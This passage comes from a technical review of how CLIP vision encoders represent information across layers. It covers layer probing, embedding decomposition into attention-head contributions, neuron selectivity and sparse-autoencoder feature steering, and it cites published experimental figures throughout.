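Their main evidence comes from nine versions of a ViT-L/14. They started with the standard CLIP recipe and made one more change for each version, keeping the data and the amount of computation fixed. They then tested frozen features from every second layer on COCO, a standard benchmark for object detection. The best layer's score rose by almost 10 points over the series, but the last layer's score stopped improving after the first change, which was to train on small images first and larger ones later.

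Two of the changes, larger batches and an optimiser that allowed a higher learning rate, mainly helped the model fit the contrastive loss. They raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 0.6 and 0.4 points respectively but did not improve detection. With the new recipe, the best layer kept improving as models grew to 1.9 billion parameters, while the last layer stagnated. Studies that tested only the last layer could therefore have concluded that larger contrastive models are no better at tasks like detection.

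Bolya and colleagues estimate that the decoder takes up the last six layers of the final ViT-L/14, but the estimate depends on the task. In the 50-block model, results on document questions suggest a decoder of about three layers, and results on tracking suggest one of 18. It seems more likely that the encoder shifts toward its final task gradually than at a fixed point, and that some kinds of information become harder to use sooner than others. If the decoder began at a fixed point, performance on all tasks should start to fall at about the same depth.

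One of the nine versions indirectly supports the decoder idea. When the researchers added the extra attention block that builds the embedding, the best layer for detection moved deeper into the network, possibly because the ordinary blocks then did less of that work. But detection scores alone can't show what the last layers compute.

### Moving features to the output

*Perception Encoder* uses alignment tuning, a further round of training, to make the last layer good at tasks for which an intermediate layer was better. For language tasks, Bolya and colleagues removed the last three blocks, attached a language model to layer 47 and trained both on 70 million samples. Afterwards, the last layer performed best in every category of language task they tested.

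Bolya and colleagues then compared the encoders before and after tuning by attaching both versions to a larger language model than the one used in tuning. The average score on documents and charts rose from 60.8 to 72.4. The score for locating an object from its description rose from 66.6 to 71.3, although the tuning data contained no examples of this task. They attribute that gain entirely to features already in the intermediate layers.

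For spatial tasks, they trained the last layer to reproduce the features of layer 41 from a frozen copy of the model. This helped detection, segmentation and depth estimation, but tracking still fell short. They added a second teacher, SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects in images, and trained the similarities between patch tokens to match those between the outlines SAM predicted at the same places. Used alone, this second teacher made every task except tracking worse. With both teachers, the last layer's tracking score rose from 42.8 to 61.5, and its depth error fell from 0.309 to 0.275. But the best layer of the original model had a depth error of 0.249, so tuning did not bring all of that layer's depth information to the output.

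### Signs of a synthetic image

A generated image can contain slight regularities in texture that real photos lack. These regularities have little to do with what the image shows, so training on typical captions would not push CLIP to keep them in its final embedding. Earlier detectors used CLIP's last layer or all its layers together. *Unraveling Hidden Representations* (Or and Azencot, 2025) compared the layers one by one and found that real and generated images are easiest to tell apart using the middle layers.

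In several tests, the middle layers were the most useful for classification. Linear classifiers were least accurate at the first and last layers, and averaged over 90% accuracy in the middle with only 15 training images. When the researchers trained a single classifier on all layers together, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero, most of the remaining weight was on the middle layers. Strong JPEG compression, which alters fine detail, reduced accuracy.

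The largest difference came from a clustering test by Or and Azencot. For each generator, they divided a mixture of real and generated images into two clusters without labels, then used a classifier trained on 200 images to determine which cluster was real. Average accuracy was 91.85% using the middle layer and 68.72% using the last layer.

This clustering test is nearly all-or-nothing. If the clusters at the last layer separate indoor from outdoor scenes, accuracy will be close to 50%, even if a trained classifier could tell real images from generated ones within each cluster. The more usual test trains a classifier on images from one generator and applies it to images from others. Averaged over the 21 sets of images in the study, a linear classifier on the middle layer alone gets 82% or 86%, depending on its training loss, while an earlier detector that used the last layer gets 81%. So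 the middle layer's advantage is much smaller with a trained classifier than with clustering. Using 19 middle layers together gives 89%, which suggests that the useful signals are spread over many layers.

### Style

The University of Toronto's *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style* reports an even larger effect of the reading method. The researchers used a style-transfer program to render pictures of 100 kinds of object in 1,000 artistic styles, so each image had independent labels for its object and its style. They tested five frozen ViT-B/16 models, including CLIP, using the class token after each of the 12 blocks.

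When class tokens from the late layers were compared by cosine similarity, the most similar other image had the same style for less than 1% of images in each of the five models, although the same tokens made it easy to find images of the same object. With a linear probe that maps the token's 768 numbers to 256 and is trained to give images in the same style similar vectors, the most similar image had the right style about 88% of the time.

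These results can both be true. Suppose one direction of the class token varies by 10 between different photos, and another varies by 1 between styles. Two renderings of the same photo in different styles are then 1 apart, while renderings of two different photos in the same style are 10 apart. The nearest neighbour is always the same photo in another style, but a linear probe can still identify the style using only the second direction.

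The probes didn't isolate style completely. As the probes got larger and used deeper layers, more of their mistakes were images of the same kind of object in the wrong style. Style transfer also gives images in the same style similar colours and textures, so recognising the style of real paintings could be harder.

The reading method matters much less for object class. On ImageNet, Perception Encoder's features gave 86.8% accuracy with nearest neighbours and 89.5% with a linear probe. Differences between objects are evidently large enough to dominate the distances between images.

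### A change near layer 21

In *BrainMCLIP*, Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025) reconstructed pictures that people had looked at in a brain scanner. They predicted CLIP features from the brain activity and passed them to an image generator. To choose the features, they compared the layers of a 24-layer CLIP encoder using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high for two layers if images that are similar in one are also similar in the other.

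Layers 11 to 20 resembled one another, but the representation changed markedly from about layer 21. The match with brain activity also weakened at layers 21 to 23, especially in areas that respond to faces, places and other categories. Including those three layers made the reconstructions worse. Xia and colleagues therefore used the average of layers 11 to 20 for detail and layer 24 for meaning.

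Their results don't fit that division neatly. Adding only the intermediate features to a text-based version of the system gave a correlation of 0.166 between the pixels of the reconstruction and the original, compared with 0.088 when only the last layer was added. The intermediate features also scored higher on a CLIP-based test of whether the reconstruction had the right content (93.95% compared with 90.38%). But some of the advantage may have come from additional brain data, because the branch for intermediate features received signals from all the visual areas, while the branch for the last layer received them only from the higher ones.

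CKA doesn't change if a layer rotates its representation or scales everything equally, but it can fall sharply if the layer stretches a few directions much more than the rest. A linear probe could still read the other directions, as in the style example, so the low CKA doesn't mean that information disappears at layer 21.

### Discarded or only harder to read?

When accuracy falls towards the output, the last layers may have discarded the information or made it harder to read. If it is only harder to read, a better decoder on the last layer could recover it, but no decoder can recover discarded information.

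A rise in accuracy with depth is easier to interpret than a fall. No layer can add information about the picture, so if a method that uses all the tokens does better at a later layer, the information must have become easier to read. A fall could mean that the information was lost or that it became harder to read, and to tell which, one has to vary the reading method or the amount of training data.

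Style in late layers is the clearest example of information that is present but hard to read. Comparing the vectors directly fails to detect it, but a linear probe recovers it from the same vectors. This is also partly true of signs that an image is synthetic, since a classifier trained on the last layer still performs well above the 50% expected from guessing.

Another test is to vary the training data, as *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) does with networks trained on class labels, mainly ResNets, when test images differ systematically from training images. In Waterbirds, one of its data sets of water birds and land birds, most water birds in the training images appear against water, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately, which might be water birds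 on land.

When the researchers trained linear probes on the same skewed bird images as the network, the worst-group accuracy was 79.4% at the last layer and 87.1% at the best earlier layer. On CelebA, a set of portraits with few blond men, the figures were 56.0% and 82.0%. But when they trained the probes on balanced images of birds, the last layer reached 93.9% and the layer before it 94.0%. The last layer thus still had the information needed to recognise the birds, but the probe trained on skewed images had relied on something else.

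On a harder version of CelebA with several misleading cues, the best intermediate layer beat the last layer by 27.0 points when the probes had at most 3% of the balanced images. With all of them, the lead shrank to 6.3 points. Much of the original gap therefore arose because the last layer required more examples. The remaining 6.3 points might be a real loss, and Uselis and Oh report that nonlinear probes gave similar results across their data sets.

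These results may not carry over to CLIP. For the vision transformers in the study, using intermediate layers changed accuracy by only −0.2 to +1.3 points, even with plenty of data from the new conditions. In an experiment with coloured digits, the last layer was still best for test images like those in training. The researchers also needed some images from the new conditions to choose the layer, even when they trained the probes without any.

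Reconstructing the image is a stricter test because it requires all the visual detail. Reconstruction quality drops by 8.7 decibels over SigLIP 2's layers, meaning the average squared error grows about sevenfold. *Beyond Language Modeling* attributes this drop to the gradual discarding of fine spatial information. But reconstruction quality also depends on the decoder. The researchers trained theirs on 3 million images and note that more data, or data better suited to the task, can reduce the loss, so the drop doesn't measure how much detail is permanently lost.

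The document results for Perception Encoder are also ambiguous because training adjusted the encoder too. Since each block only adds to the residual stream, the last three blocks could in principle have learned to add almost nothing and pass on the features of layer 47. The gap of 9.3 points shows that they didn't learn this within the training budget, but not whether the original last layer contained the missing information. Alignment tuning has the same limitation, since the improved last layer may get its information from earlier blocks by a new route.

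A more direct test would freeze Perception Encoder and train a separate network to predict the patch tokens of layer 41 from those of layer 50. If the predictions were accurate on new images, the last layers would have lost nothing that layer 41 contains. If they were not, the network might be too small or have too little training data, so one would have to repeat the test with larger networks and more images. If the error then stopped shrinking, that would be good evidence that the last layers had lost information.

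### Why there is no single best layer

The best layer for one task can be a poor choice for another. In Perception Encoder, the best layer is 32 for tracking, 39 for depth estimation, 44 for segmentation and 47 for questions about documents. These differences also depend on the decoder used for each task. Tracking only compares tokens, while the language model that answers the document questions can combine information from the whole image. With a trained decoder, the best layer for tracking might well be later.

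Pooling can change the answer just as much. To distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle, a model has to connect each colour with its shape. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tested linear probes for this on a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14. A probe on the image's summary vector got 99.4% on ordinary test images but only 5.7% on a stricter test with pairs of contrasting images. On the stricter test, a probe on the averaged tokens got 2.2%, and one with a "foveated" readout, which concentrates on part of the image, got 99.1%. The foveated result suggests that CLIP does represent which colour belongs to which shape, even though the other two probes mostly failed to recover it. On a similar task with real photos, however, the foveated readout got only 15.6%, compared with about 1% for the other two.

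An apparent effect of depth can be an effect of pooling. With the skewed training images of birds, Uselis and Oh got a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% from layer 7 of a ResNet and 79.4% from layer 8. According to their description, the only step between those layers is averaging the features over all positions in the image. Averaging mixes the bird's features with those of the background and extracts nothing new from the image. A probe on layer 7 can give more weight to the positions where birds usually appear.

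## How do the last layers turn intermediate features into an embedding that matches text?

Bolya and colleagues compared how well features from each layer of Perception Encoder served different tasks, and inferred that the last layers act as a decoder. Researchers can examine this decoding more directly in CLIP's vision transformers, because the final embedding is the sum of one term from each step of the encoder. Most of the terms that distinguish one image from another come from attention steps in the last few blocks. These steps collect information from the patch tokens and add it to the class token along directions that match text.

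### The embedding as a sum

Let $a^l$ be what the attention step of block $l$ adds to the class token, and $m^l$ what the feedforward step adds. The class token after the last block is then its starting value plus everything the blocks have added:

$$z^L=z^0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}a^l+\sum_{l=1}^{L}m^l$$

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. Without the final normalisation, the projection $W$ therefore gives

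$$\text{embedding}=Wz^0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}Wa^l+\sum_{l=1}^{L}Wm^l$$

This gives 49 vectors for the 24 blocks of ViT-L/14. Each lies in the shared image-text space, so one can compare it with text embeddings.

The final normalisation complicates this because it divides the class token by a standard deviation that depends on all the terms together. Gandelsman and colleagues, who derived the decomposition in 2023, therefore run the image through the encoder, record the mean and standard deviation of the final class token, and treat both as fixed. The normalisation then only multiplies each number in the class token and adds a constant. They merge the multiplication into $W$ and split the constant equally among the terms.

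Here is an example with invented numbers and only two classes. Each cell gives a term's contribution to the scores for "dog" and "bicycle":

| Term | Dog photo | Bicycle photo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting class token | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Early attention | 0.2 and 0 | 0 and 0.2 |
| Feedforward steps | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Late attention | 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 |
| Total | 6.2 and 4 | 3 and 7.2 |

The higher total gives the right answer for both photos. Mean ablation tests how much this result depends on a given term by replacing the term with its average over many images. The feedforward term makes up a large part of the totals, but replacing it changes nothing because it is the same for both photos. Replacing late attention with its average of 1.5 and 1.5 changes the dog photo's totals to 4.7 and 5.5, so the model mistakes the dog for a bicycle. Mean ablation thus measures how much the result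 depends on a term's variation between images.

### Attention in the last four blocks

Gandelsman and colleagues applied mean ablation to three OpenCLIP models and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet:

| Model | Original | Feedforward terms averaged | Class token's attention to itself also averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 73.87% |
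| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.29% |

Averaging out the direct contributions of every feedforward step lowered accuracy by only one to three points. The researchers then averaged out the attention terms cumulatively, one block at a time from the first. Accuracy hardly changed until they reached the last four blocks, where it fell sharply. In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025), similar ablations on four CLIP vision transformers again lowered accuracy most when applied to the attention terms.

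The last column of the table shows that the information that matters in the late attention steps comes from the patch tokens. The class token can also attend to itself, but averaging out what it gets from itself makes almost no difference.

One can also trace it to particular patches, because the output of an attention step is itself a sum over heads and tokens:

$$a^l=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\alpha_i^{l,h}\,M^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}$$

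Here $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the share of attention that head $h$ gives to token $i$, and $M^{l,h}$ is the matrix the head applies to the tokens. The formula omits the normalisation before the attention step. Projecting each term and comparing it with the text embedding for "dog" gives a map of the patches that raise the "dog" score. Gandelsman and colleagues turned such maps into outlines of the objects in 4,276 ImageNet photos. The outlines were right for 75.2% of pixels, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method they tested. This suggests that the class-specific part of the embedding comes largely from patches on the object.

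### What a direct effect leaves out

A step's contribution to this sum is its direct effect on the embedding, which includes only what the step writes to the class token. Anything it writes to the patch tokens has no direct effect, because the encoder discards those tokens at the end. Neither does anything it writes to the class token along a direction that the projection ignores. The ablations therefore don't show that the first 20 blocks of ViT-L/14 do nothing for classification or contain no class information.

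Early blocks can produce features that separate dogs from bicycles, and late attention can then carry those features to the class token in the form that text embeddings use. The ablations are therefore compatible with the evidence that classes can be decoded much earlier, such as the class-rate results at the middle blocks of ViT-B/32.

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) traces part of this route. Suppose a neuron, meaning one unit in the hidden layer of a feedforward step, has an activation of 4 on the patch with the dog's ear. In a later attention head, the class token's attention weight on that patch is 0.25, and the head's matrix converts each unit of the neuron's activation into 1.5 units of "dog". The neuron then adds 4 × 0.25 × 1.5 = 1.5 to the "dog" score, although its direct effect through that patch is zero.

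Adding up these contributions over all tokens and all later attention heads gives the neuron's second-order effect:

$$\phi_n=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_h\sum_i p_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\;W M^{l',h}v_n$$

In this formula, $l$ is the neuron's block, $p_i$ is its activation on token $i$, and $v_n$ is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream per unit of activation. The formula includes only paths that go through one later attention step and then straight to the output. It leaves out paths through other neurons and the neuron's influence on where later heads attend.

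A neuron's second-order effect is its effect on the embedding through later attention steps. In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, replacing these effects with their average for all neurons in a block lowered ImageNet accuracy most at blocks 9 to 11. The attention steps with the largest direct effects come right after, in blocks 10 to 12. So the feedforward steps that seem unimportant when only direct effects are counted supply much of what the last attention steps pass on. In ViT-L/14, the largest drop in accuracy was smaller, and the drops were spread over more blocks.

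Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for less than 2% of images and pointed in roughly the same direction of the shared space each time. Replacing each neuron's effect with a multiple of that direction, plus a constant, hardly changed accuracy. At block 10, the main direction explained only 48% of the variance, so much of the remaining variation seems to have little to do with ImageNet classes.

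A more obvious experiment is to replace the neurons' activations with their averages, run the rest of the encoder and see what changes. This measures the indirect effect, which includes every route to the output. Doing this at block 10 left accuracy at 52.3%, compared with 29.6% after averaging out only the second-order effects. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later components make up for the missing ones. The 52.3% therefore shows how well the encoder copes without these neurons' normal activity. Later components can't compensate when only the second-order effects are averaged out, so the 29.6% shows how much of the encoder's usual output passes through the neurons.

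### Why CLIP's ResNets need a different decomposition

CLIP's ResNet versions also add each block's output to a running total, but they then apply a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, so the result can't be split into a sum of separate contributions from each layer. If one layer contributes 3 and another −2, the ReLU of their sum is 1, but the ReLUs of the separate contributions add up to 3.

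Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, decomposed only the last stage of the image encoder, where an attention layer pools the grid of features. They split the embedding into one term for each pair of a neuron in the last convolutional block and a head in the pooling layer. Reducing each term to a single direction left the ResNet's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 70.7%. Accuracy fell to 66.9% when each neuron had one direction shared across all heads, and was 70.0% with four shared directions per neuron.

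The same neuron can contribute different things through different attention heads. One neuron responded most strongly to pictures of butterflies, but its contribution through one head was largest for clothing with butterflies on it. Accuracy depended mostly on a minority of the neuron-head pairs, since averaging out the weakest 80% lowered it by only about 5%.

These results extend the findings on vision transformers to ResNets. In both architectures, a neuron's contribution through later attention can be described by one or a few directions. However, the method can't show what a ResNet's earlier layers contribute.

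### Describing an attention head in words

After projection, the output of a late attention head lies in the shared space, so text embeddings can help describe it. The 2023 paper by Gandelsman and colleagues introduced an algorithm called TextSpan to do this. It starts with a head's contributions to the embeddings of many images and a pool of 3,498 short descriptions, most of them written by ChatGPT. It picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variance in the contributions across images. Then it removes that direction from the contributions and the other descriptions, and repeats the search.

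Two heads in block 23 of ViT-L/14 have especially clear descriptions. The top descriptions for one are "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", so the researchers labelled it "Shapes". The top descriptions for the other are "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" and "Minimalist white backdrop", and they labelled it "Colors". Searching for similar images using only the output of a colour head returned images with matching colours.

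Many heads have no such theme. The top five descriptions for one head in block 21 include "Image snapped in Spain", "An image of a Preschool Teacher" and "A breeze". The labels also depend on the pool of candidate descriptions. After seeing early results, the researchers asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of the patterns they had found, such as colours and letters, which made those labels easier to find.

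With 60 descriptions for each head in the last four blocks and all other terms replaced by their averages, the model reached 72.77% on ImageNet, compared with 75.25% originally. This gives only limited support to the labels, because a head in ViT-L/14 works internally with 64 numbers per token. Its output can therefore vary in only about 64 directions, and almost any 60 of them would preserve most of it. ChatGPT's descriptions also preserved more accuracy than common English words or random directions at every number per head tested, starting from ten, which is stronger evidence for the labels.

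Better evidence comes from an intervention by Gandelsman and colleagues, who averaged out the direct effects of the heads they had labelled as encoding location to reduce the influence of misleading backgrounds in Waterbirds. This raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on its worst group from 47.7% to 72.9%. Averaging out ten random heads also raised it, to 57.7% in the best of five attempts, so only part of the gain is clearly due to choosing heads by their labels. For ViT-H/14, averaging out the location heads raised accuracy from 37.2% to 43.3%, while averaging out random heads made no difference.

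### Reading the heads from their weights

TextSpan needs images, and the images influence what it finds. A head that distinguishes types of handwriting would look idle on a data set without handwriting. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, a paper at the computer vision conference CVPR, start from the weights instead. They use singular value decomposition to write a head's matrix as

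$$M=\sum_{k=1}^{64}s_k\,o_k r_k^\top$$

The head writes direction $o_k$ to the class token in proportion to how much of direction $r_k$ a token contains, scaled by $s_k$. The last four blocks of ViT-L/14 have 64 heads in total, each with 64 such pairs, which makes 4,096 pairs.

The method describes an output direction by building it up from the text embeddings of a few concepts, chosen from a dictionary of 1.35 million. At each step it picks a concept close to the part of the direction not yet explained, with a bonus for similarity to the concepts already picked. Without the bonus, the reconstruction is more accurate but the concepts form a less coherent set.

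Both methods used an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 trained on the same data, so one can compare their published examples. For three heads, they agree well:

| Head (numbered from 0) | From activations on images | From the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Block 21, head 4 | "Image with a pair of subjects", "Image with five subjects" | "two girls", "two combatants" |
| Block 22, head 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada" | "ocean beach", "southern california" |
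| Block 23, head 7 | "Serene winter wonderland", "Crisp autumn leaves" | "late december", "barren trees in winter" |

The weights allow a finer description because each entry in the last column describes only one of a head's 64 directions. This supports the idea that some late heads specialise in properties such as number, place and season, although Gentile and colleagues may have chosen unusually clear examples.

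They also repeated the Waterbirds test. A language model rated how closely each direction's concepts related to backgrounds or locations, and they set the strength of the closely related directions to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%. Deleting the location heads entirely gave 68.0%. But the 2023 paper had reached 72.9% by replacing those heads' contributions with averages instead of zeros, so the comparison doesn't show that editing individual directions works better than the original method.

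The method also needs some data. According to the supplement to *From Weights to Concepts*, it corrects for the gap between image and text embeddings using the average embedding of images from a data set of 12 million. More importantly, the weights show what a head can write, but not how often it does so, which depends on the tokens it receives and where it attends. Gentile and colleagues leave the feedforward steps to future work, so their method doesn't explain how the features that the heads read arise.

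### CLIP's output head on earlier blocks

If the late attention steps translate features into the form that text embeddings use, CLIP's output head should work poorly when applied before those steps. Applying the head after each block and measuring zero-shot accuracy would test this. No one appears to have published such results for every block of a standard CLIP model.

Published work on this question mostly examines individual images or components. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024) applied the output head to single patches and found that the scores formed a rough segmentation of the image. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) cites this work as showing that the method can interpret CLIP's intermediate states. *From What to How* (2025) applies the output head to single components inside CLIP and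 warns that the result is only a rough guide to their importance. The calculation treats each component as if it were the whole embedding, so it ignores the component's size and its interactions with the others.

The mean ablations show that the model can do without the direct effects of early attention, but those effects might still contain class information that the late steps duplicate. In the invented example, early attention alone favours the right class for both photos. Just before late attention, however, the feedforward steps have already added their constant 2 for "dog" and 3 for "bicycle". The dog photo then has totals of 3.2 for "dog" and 4 for "bicycle", and the bicycle photo has 3 and 4.2, so the output head applied at this point would choose "bicycle" for both. A linear probe could still tell the photos apart. Output-head accuracy at block 6 could therefore be low even if class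 information is already aligned with text, because a constant offset can hide it.

The nearest thing to a published accuracy comes from work on making models smaller. Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues (2024), in *TOAST*, replaced one block of an OpenCLIP ViT-B at a time with a linear map. They fitted the map to 3,000 images so that it predicted the block's output from its input, and left everything else unchanged. The zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet were:

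| Replaced block | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.21% |
| 2 | 57.93% |
| 3 | 64.20% |
| 4 | 66.35% |
| 5 | 64.65% |
| 6 | 64.86% |
| 7 | 58.05% |
| 8 | 61.56% |
| 9 | 58.53% |
| 10 | 52.32% |
| 11 | 59.21% |
| 12 | 22.64% |

Replacing any one of these blocks causes a drop of at least 3.9 points, compared with 3.2 points for ViT-B/16 when Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct effects of all its feedforward steps with their averages. Early and middle blocks matter mostly because later blocks use their output.

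The last row is equivalent to applying the output head to block 11's output after correcting it with a linear map. Its accuracy of 22.64% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, but the model still loses two thirds of its accuracy. This loss is consistent with late attention being important, because the map processes each token separately and can't move information from the patches to the class token as the last attention step does.

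Cannistraci and colleagues conclude that the later layers capture critical information that earlier ones can't replace. The figure may exaggerate this, because the same map is applied to every token. If the fit weighted all tokens equally, the class token contributed very little to the error, although it is the only token used after the last block.

Part of the loss may also come from a mismatch with the output head. Cannistraci and colleagues tested this with a small vision transformer trained on class labels. With its last block replaced, the model lost 47 points using the original output layer, but only 9 or 14 points (the paper gives both figures) using a newly trained linear classifier. They tested the modified CLIP only with the fixed text embeddings. Training a linear classifier on its output would show how much of its 48-point loss comes from the same kind of mismatch.

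## What do individual neurons and sparse features inside CLIP respond to?

A linear probe can identify dogs at a layer even if no single neuron responds only to dogs. Suppose two neurons have these activations for three classes:

| | Dog | Bicycle | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds equally to dogs and bicycles, and neuron 2 responds equally to dogs and soup. Their sum is 2 for dogs and 1 for the other classes, so a threshold of 1.5 on the sum picks out the dogs. A threshold on neuron 1 minus neuron 2 picks out the bicycles. The two neurons together represent the class "dog", and each neuron helps represent two classes.

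Superposition is when a layer represents more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons could represent three objects if a bicycle activates only the first, a bowl of soup activates only the second, and a dog activates both. If activations add up, a photo of a bicycle next to a bowl of soup gives both neurons an activation of 1, the same as a photo of a dog. Superposition therefore works best when few features occur together.

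### Class selectivity

A common measure of how far a neuron favours one class comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. It compares the highest class mean, $\mu_{\max}$, with the mean activation over all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

The result is 1 if the neuron is active for only one class and 0 if its mean is the same for every class. Both neurons in the example have a highest mean of 1 and an average of 0.5 over the other two classes, so their selectivity is 0.33.

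Morcos and colleagues point out the measure's main weakness, which is that a neuron with a little information about every class gets a low score. The measure also doesn't account for variances, and it works only if activations are never negative. That was true of their networks but is not true of CLIP's residual stream. For example, with means of 1 and −0.5, the formula gives 3.

In their convolutional networks, selectivity rose with depth, as probe accuracy usually does. However, selectivity was a poor indicator of a neuron's importance. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, removing highly selective units tended to hurt performance less than removing others (a rank correlation of −0.43), mostly because of units in the early layers. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) likewise found that removing the most selective units of a trained ResNet-50 lowered accuracy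 less than removing random ones.

Removing a single unit can understate its role if other units carry the same information, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) discusses. Averages over all classes can also hide large effects. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites earlier work in which selective neurons mattered little for overall accuracy but a great deal for individual classes. These studies mostly concern networks trained on class labels, so their results may not hold for CLIP.

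### Multimodal neurons

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that some neurons in CLIP respond to one person or thing in many forms. Neuroscientists described similar cells in the human brain in 2005. The best-known cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Goh and colleagues studied a ResNet version of CLIP, using the images that activated each neuron most and artificial images optimised to activate it.

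One neuron in CLIP responded to photos of spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn. Others responded to regions of the world, facial expressions or art styles. According to OpenAI, most neurons it examined were easy to interpret, and the highest layers group images by ideas rather than by appearance.

The same breadth makes CLIP's classifications easy to manipulate. A "finance" neuron responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and adding that string to a photo of a dog could make the model classify the dog as a piggy bank.

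CLIP could often recognise that a photo was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no "San Francisco" neuron. They suspected that CLIP represented the location as a direction combining many neurons, or in some more complicated form.

Single neurons in CLIP's vision transformers can also respond to several unrelated things. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) ran 500 artificial images of coloured shapes through a ViT-L/14 and recorded the 1,024 outputs of each feedforward step. They looked for outputs whose 30 most activating images shared a few properties. Output 563 in block 16 responded to circles, squares and the colour pink.

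Pairs of properties that shared more neurons were also closer together in the final embedding, but the correlation was weak. The mixing of properties within single neurons is unsurprising, because these outputs go straight into the residual stream, whose axes have no special status.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

If meaningful features are directions rather than neurons, one has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this for one layer without using labels. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

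$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_j f_j d_j$$

Each feature $j$ has a direction $d_j$ of length 1, and $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. CLIP itself stays frozen. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity. In the example with two neurons, suppose the autoencoder has one direction for each class. It could rebuild a dog's activations of 1 and 1 from the "bicycle" and "soup" directions, with a total activity of 2. Using the "dog" direction alone takes an activity of only 1.41 (the length of the vector), so its penalty is lower. Another version, Top-K, has no activity penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations.

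In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of ViT-B/32. Each autoencoder expanded the 768 numbers per token into 49,152 features. They number the layers from 0 to 11, so their layer 11 is the output of block 12.

With 64 active features per token, the autoencoder explained 83% of the variance of the residual stream after block 2 and 78% after block 12. The percentage followed no steady trend between those blocks. The lowest was 68%, after block 3.

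If the number of active features isn't fixed, it can vary with depth. These are the results for the output of the feedforward step in an early and a middle block, with the same penalty:

| | Block 1 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 89% | 77% |
| Active features per token, on average | 57 | 368 |
| Active features on the class token | 3 | 31 |

The deeper output needs more features, and the autoencoder still reconstructs it less well. Part of the difference may come from activation size, because the same penalty weighs more heavily on small activations. In the residual stream, the class token goes from few active features to many at around blocks 7 and 8. This fits the evidence that the class token collects most of its image information late.

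The share of variance that a reconstruction explains is a poor guide to how much the model needs the unexplained part. When Joseph and colleagues replaced the feedforward output of block 2 with a reconstruction that explained 82% of the variance, CLIP's classification loss rose from 3.41 to 4.52. At block 6, a reconstruction that explained less of the variance (77%) raised the loss only to 3.47.

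For the residual stream, the reported loss is exactly 6.762 with and without the reconstruction at all 11 blocks listed. Identical losses are hard to believe when the reconstruction misses up to 32% of the variance, so these figures don't show whether the missing variance matters.

### Steering

To test what individual features do, Joseph and colleagues set the activation of one feature at a time to a very high value on every patch, ran the rest of the encoder, and measured how CLIP's probabilities over a 5,000-word vocabulary changed. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes. It is about 1 if all the probability moves to one word and 0.1 if it spreads evenly over ten.

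After the last block, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word. One of them made CLIP choose "dragon" whatever the picture showed. A feature labelled "apache" affected several words related to helicopters, such as "aviation" and "rescue".

Steering the sampled features reached about 550 words of the vocabulary, while steering a quarter of the layer's neurons (192) reached about 50. The neurons reached more words per unit, so the autoencoder's advantage is the number of directions it offers. The researchers also suggest that such strong steering may push activations far outside their normal range. A feature's effect at that strength may therefore differ from its effect on ordinary photos.

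Suppressing features is closer to how the model normally operates. Joseph and colleagues did this on CelebA, where the task was to classify portraits by gender and hair colour was the misleading cue. They found features that were more active on portraits of blond people and set them to zero. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 77.8% to 81.1% at blocks 8 and 9, while removing random features made almost no difference. When they allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4 points, the best worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, at block 10.

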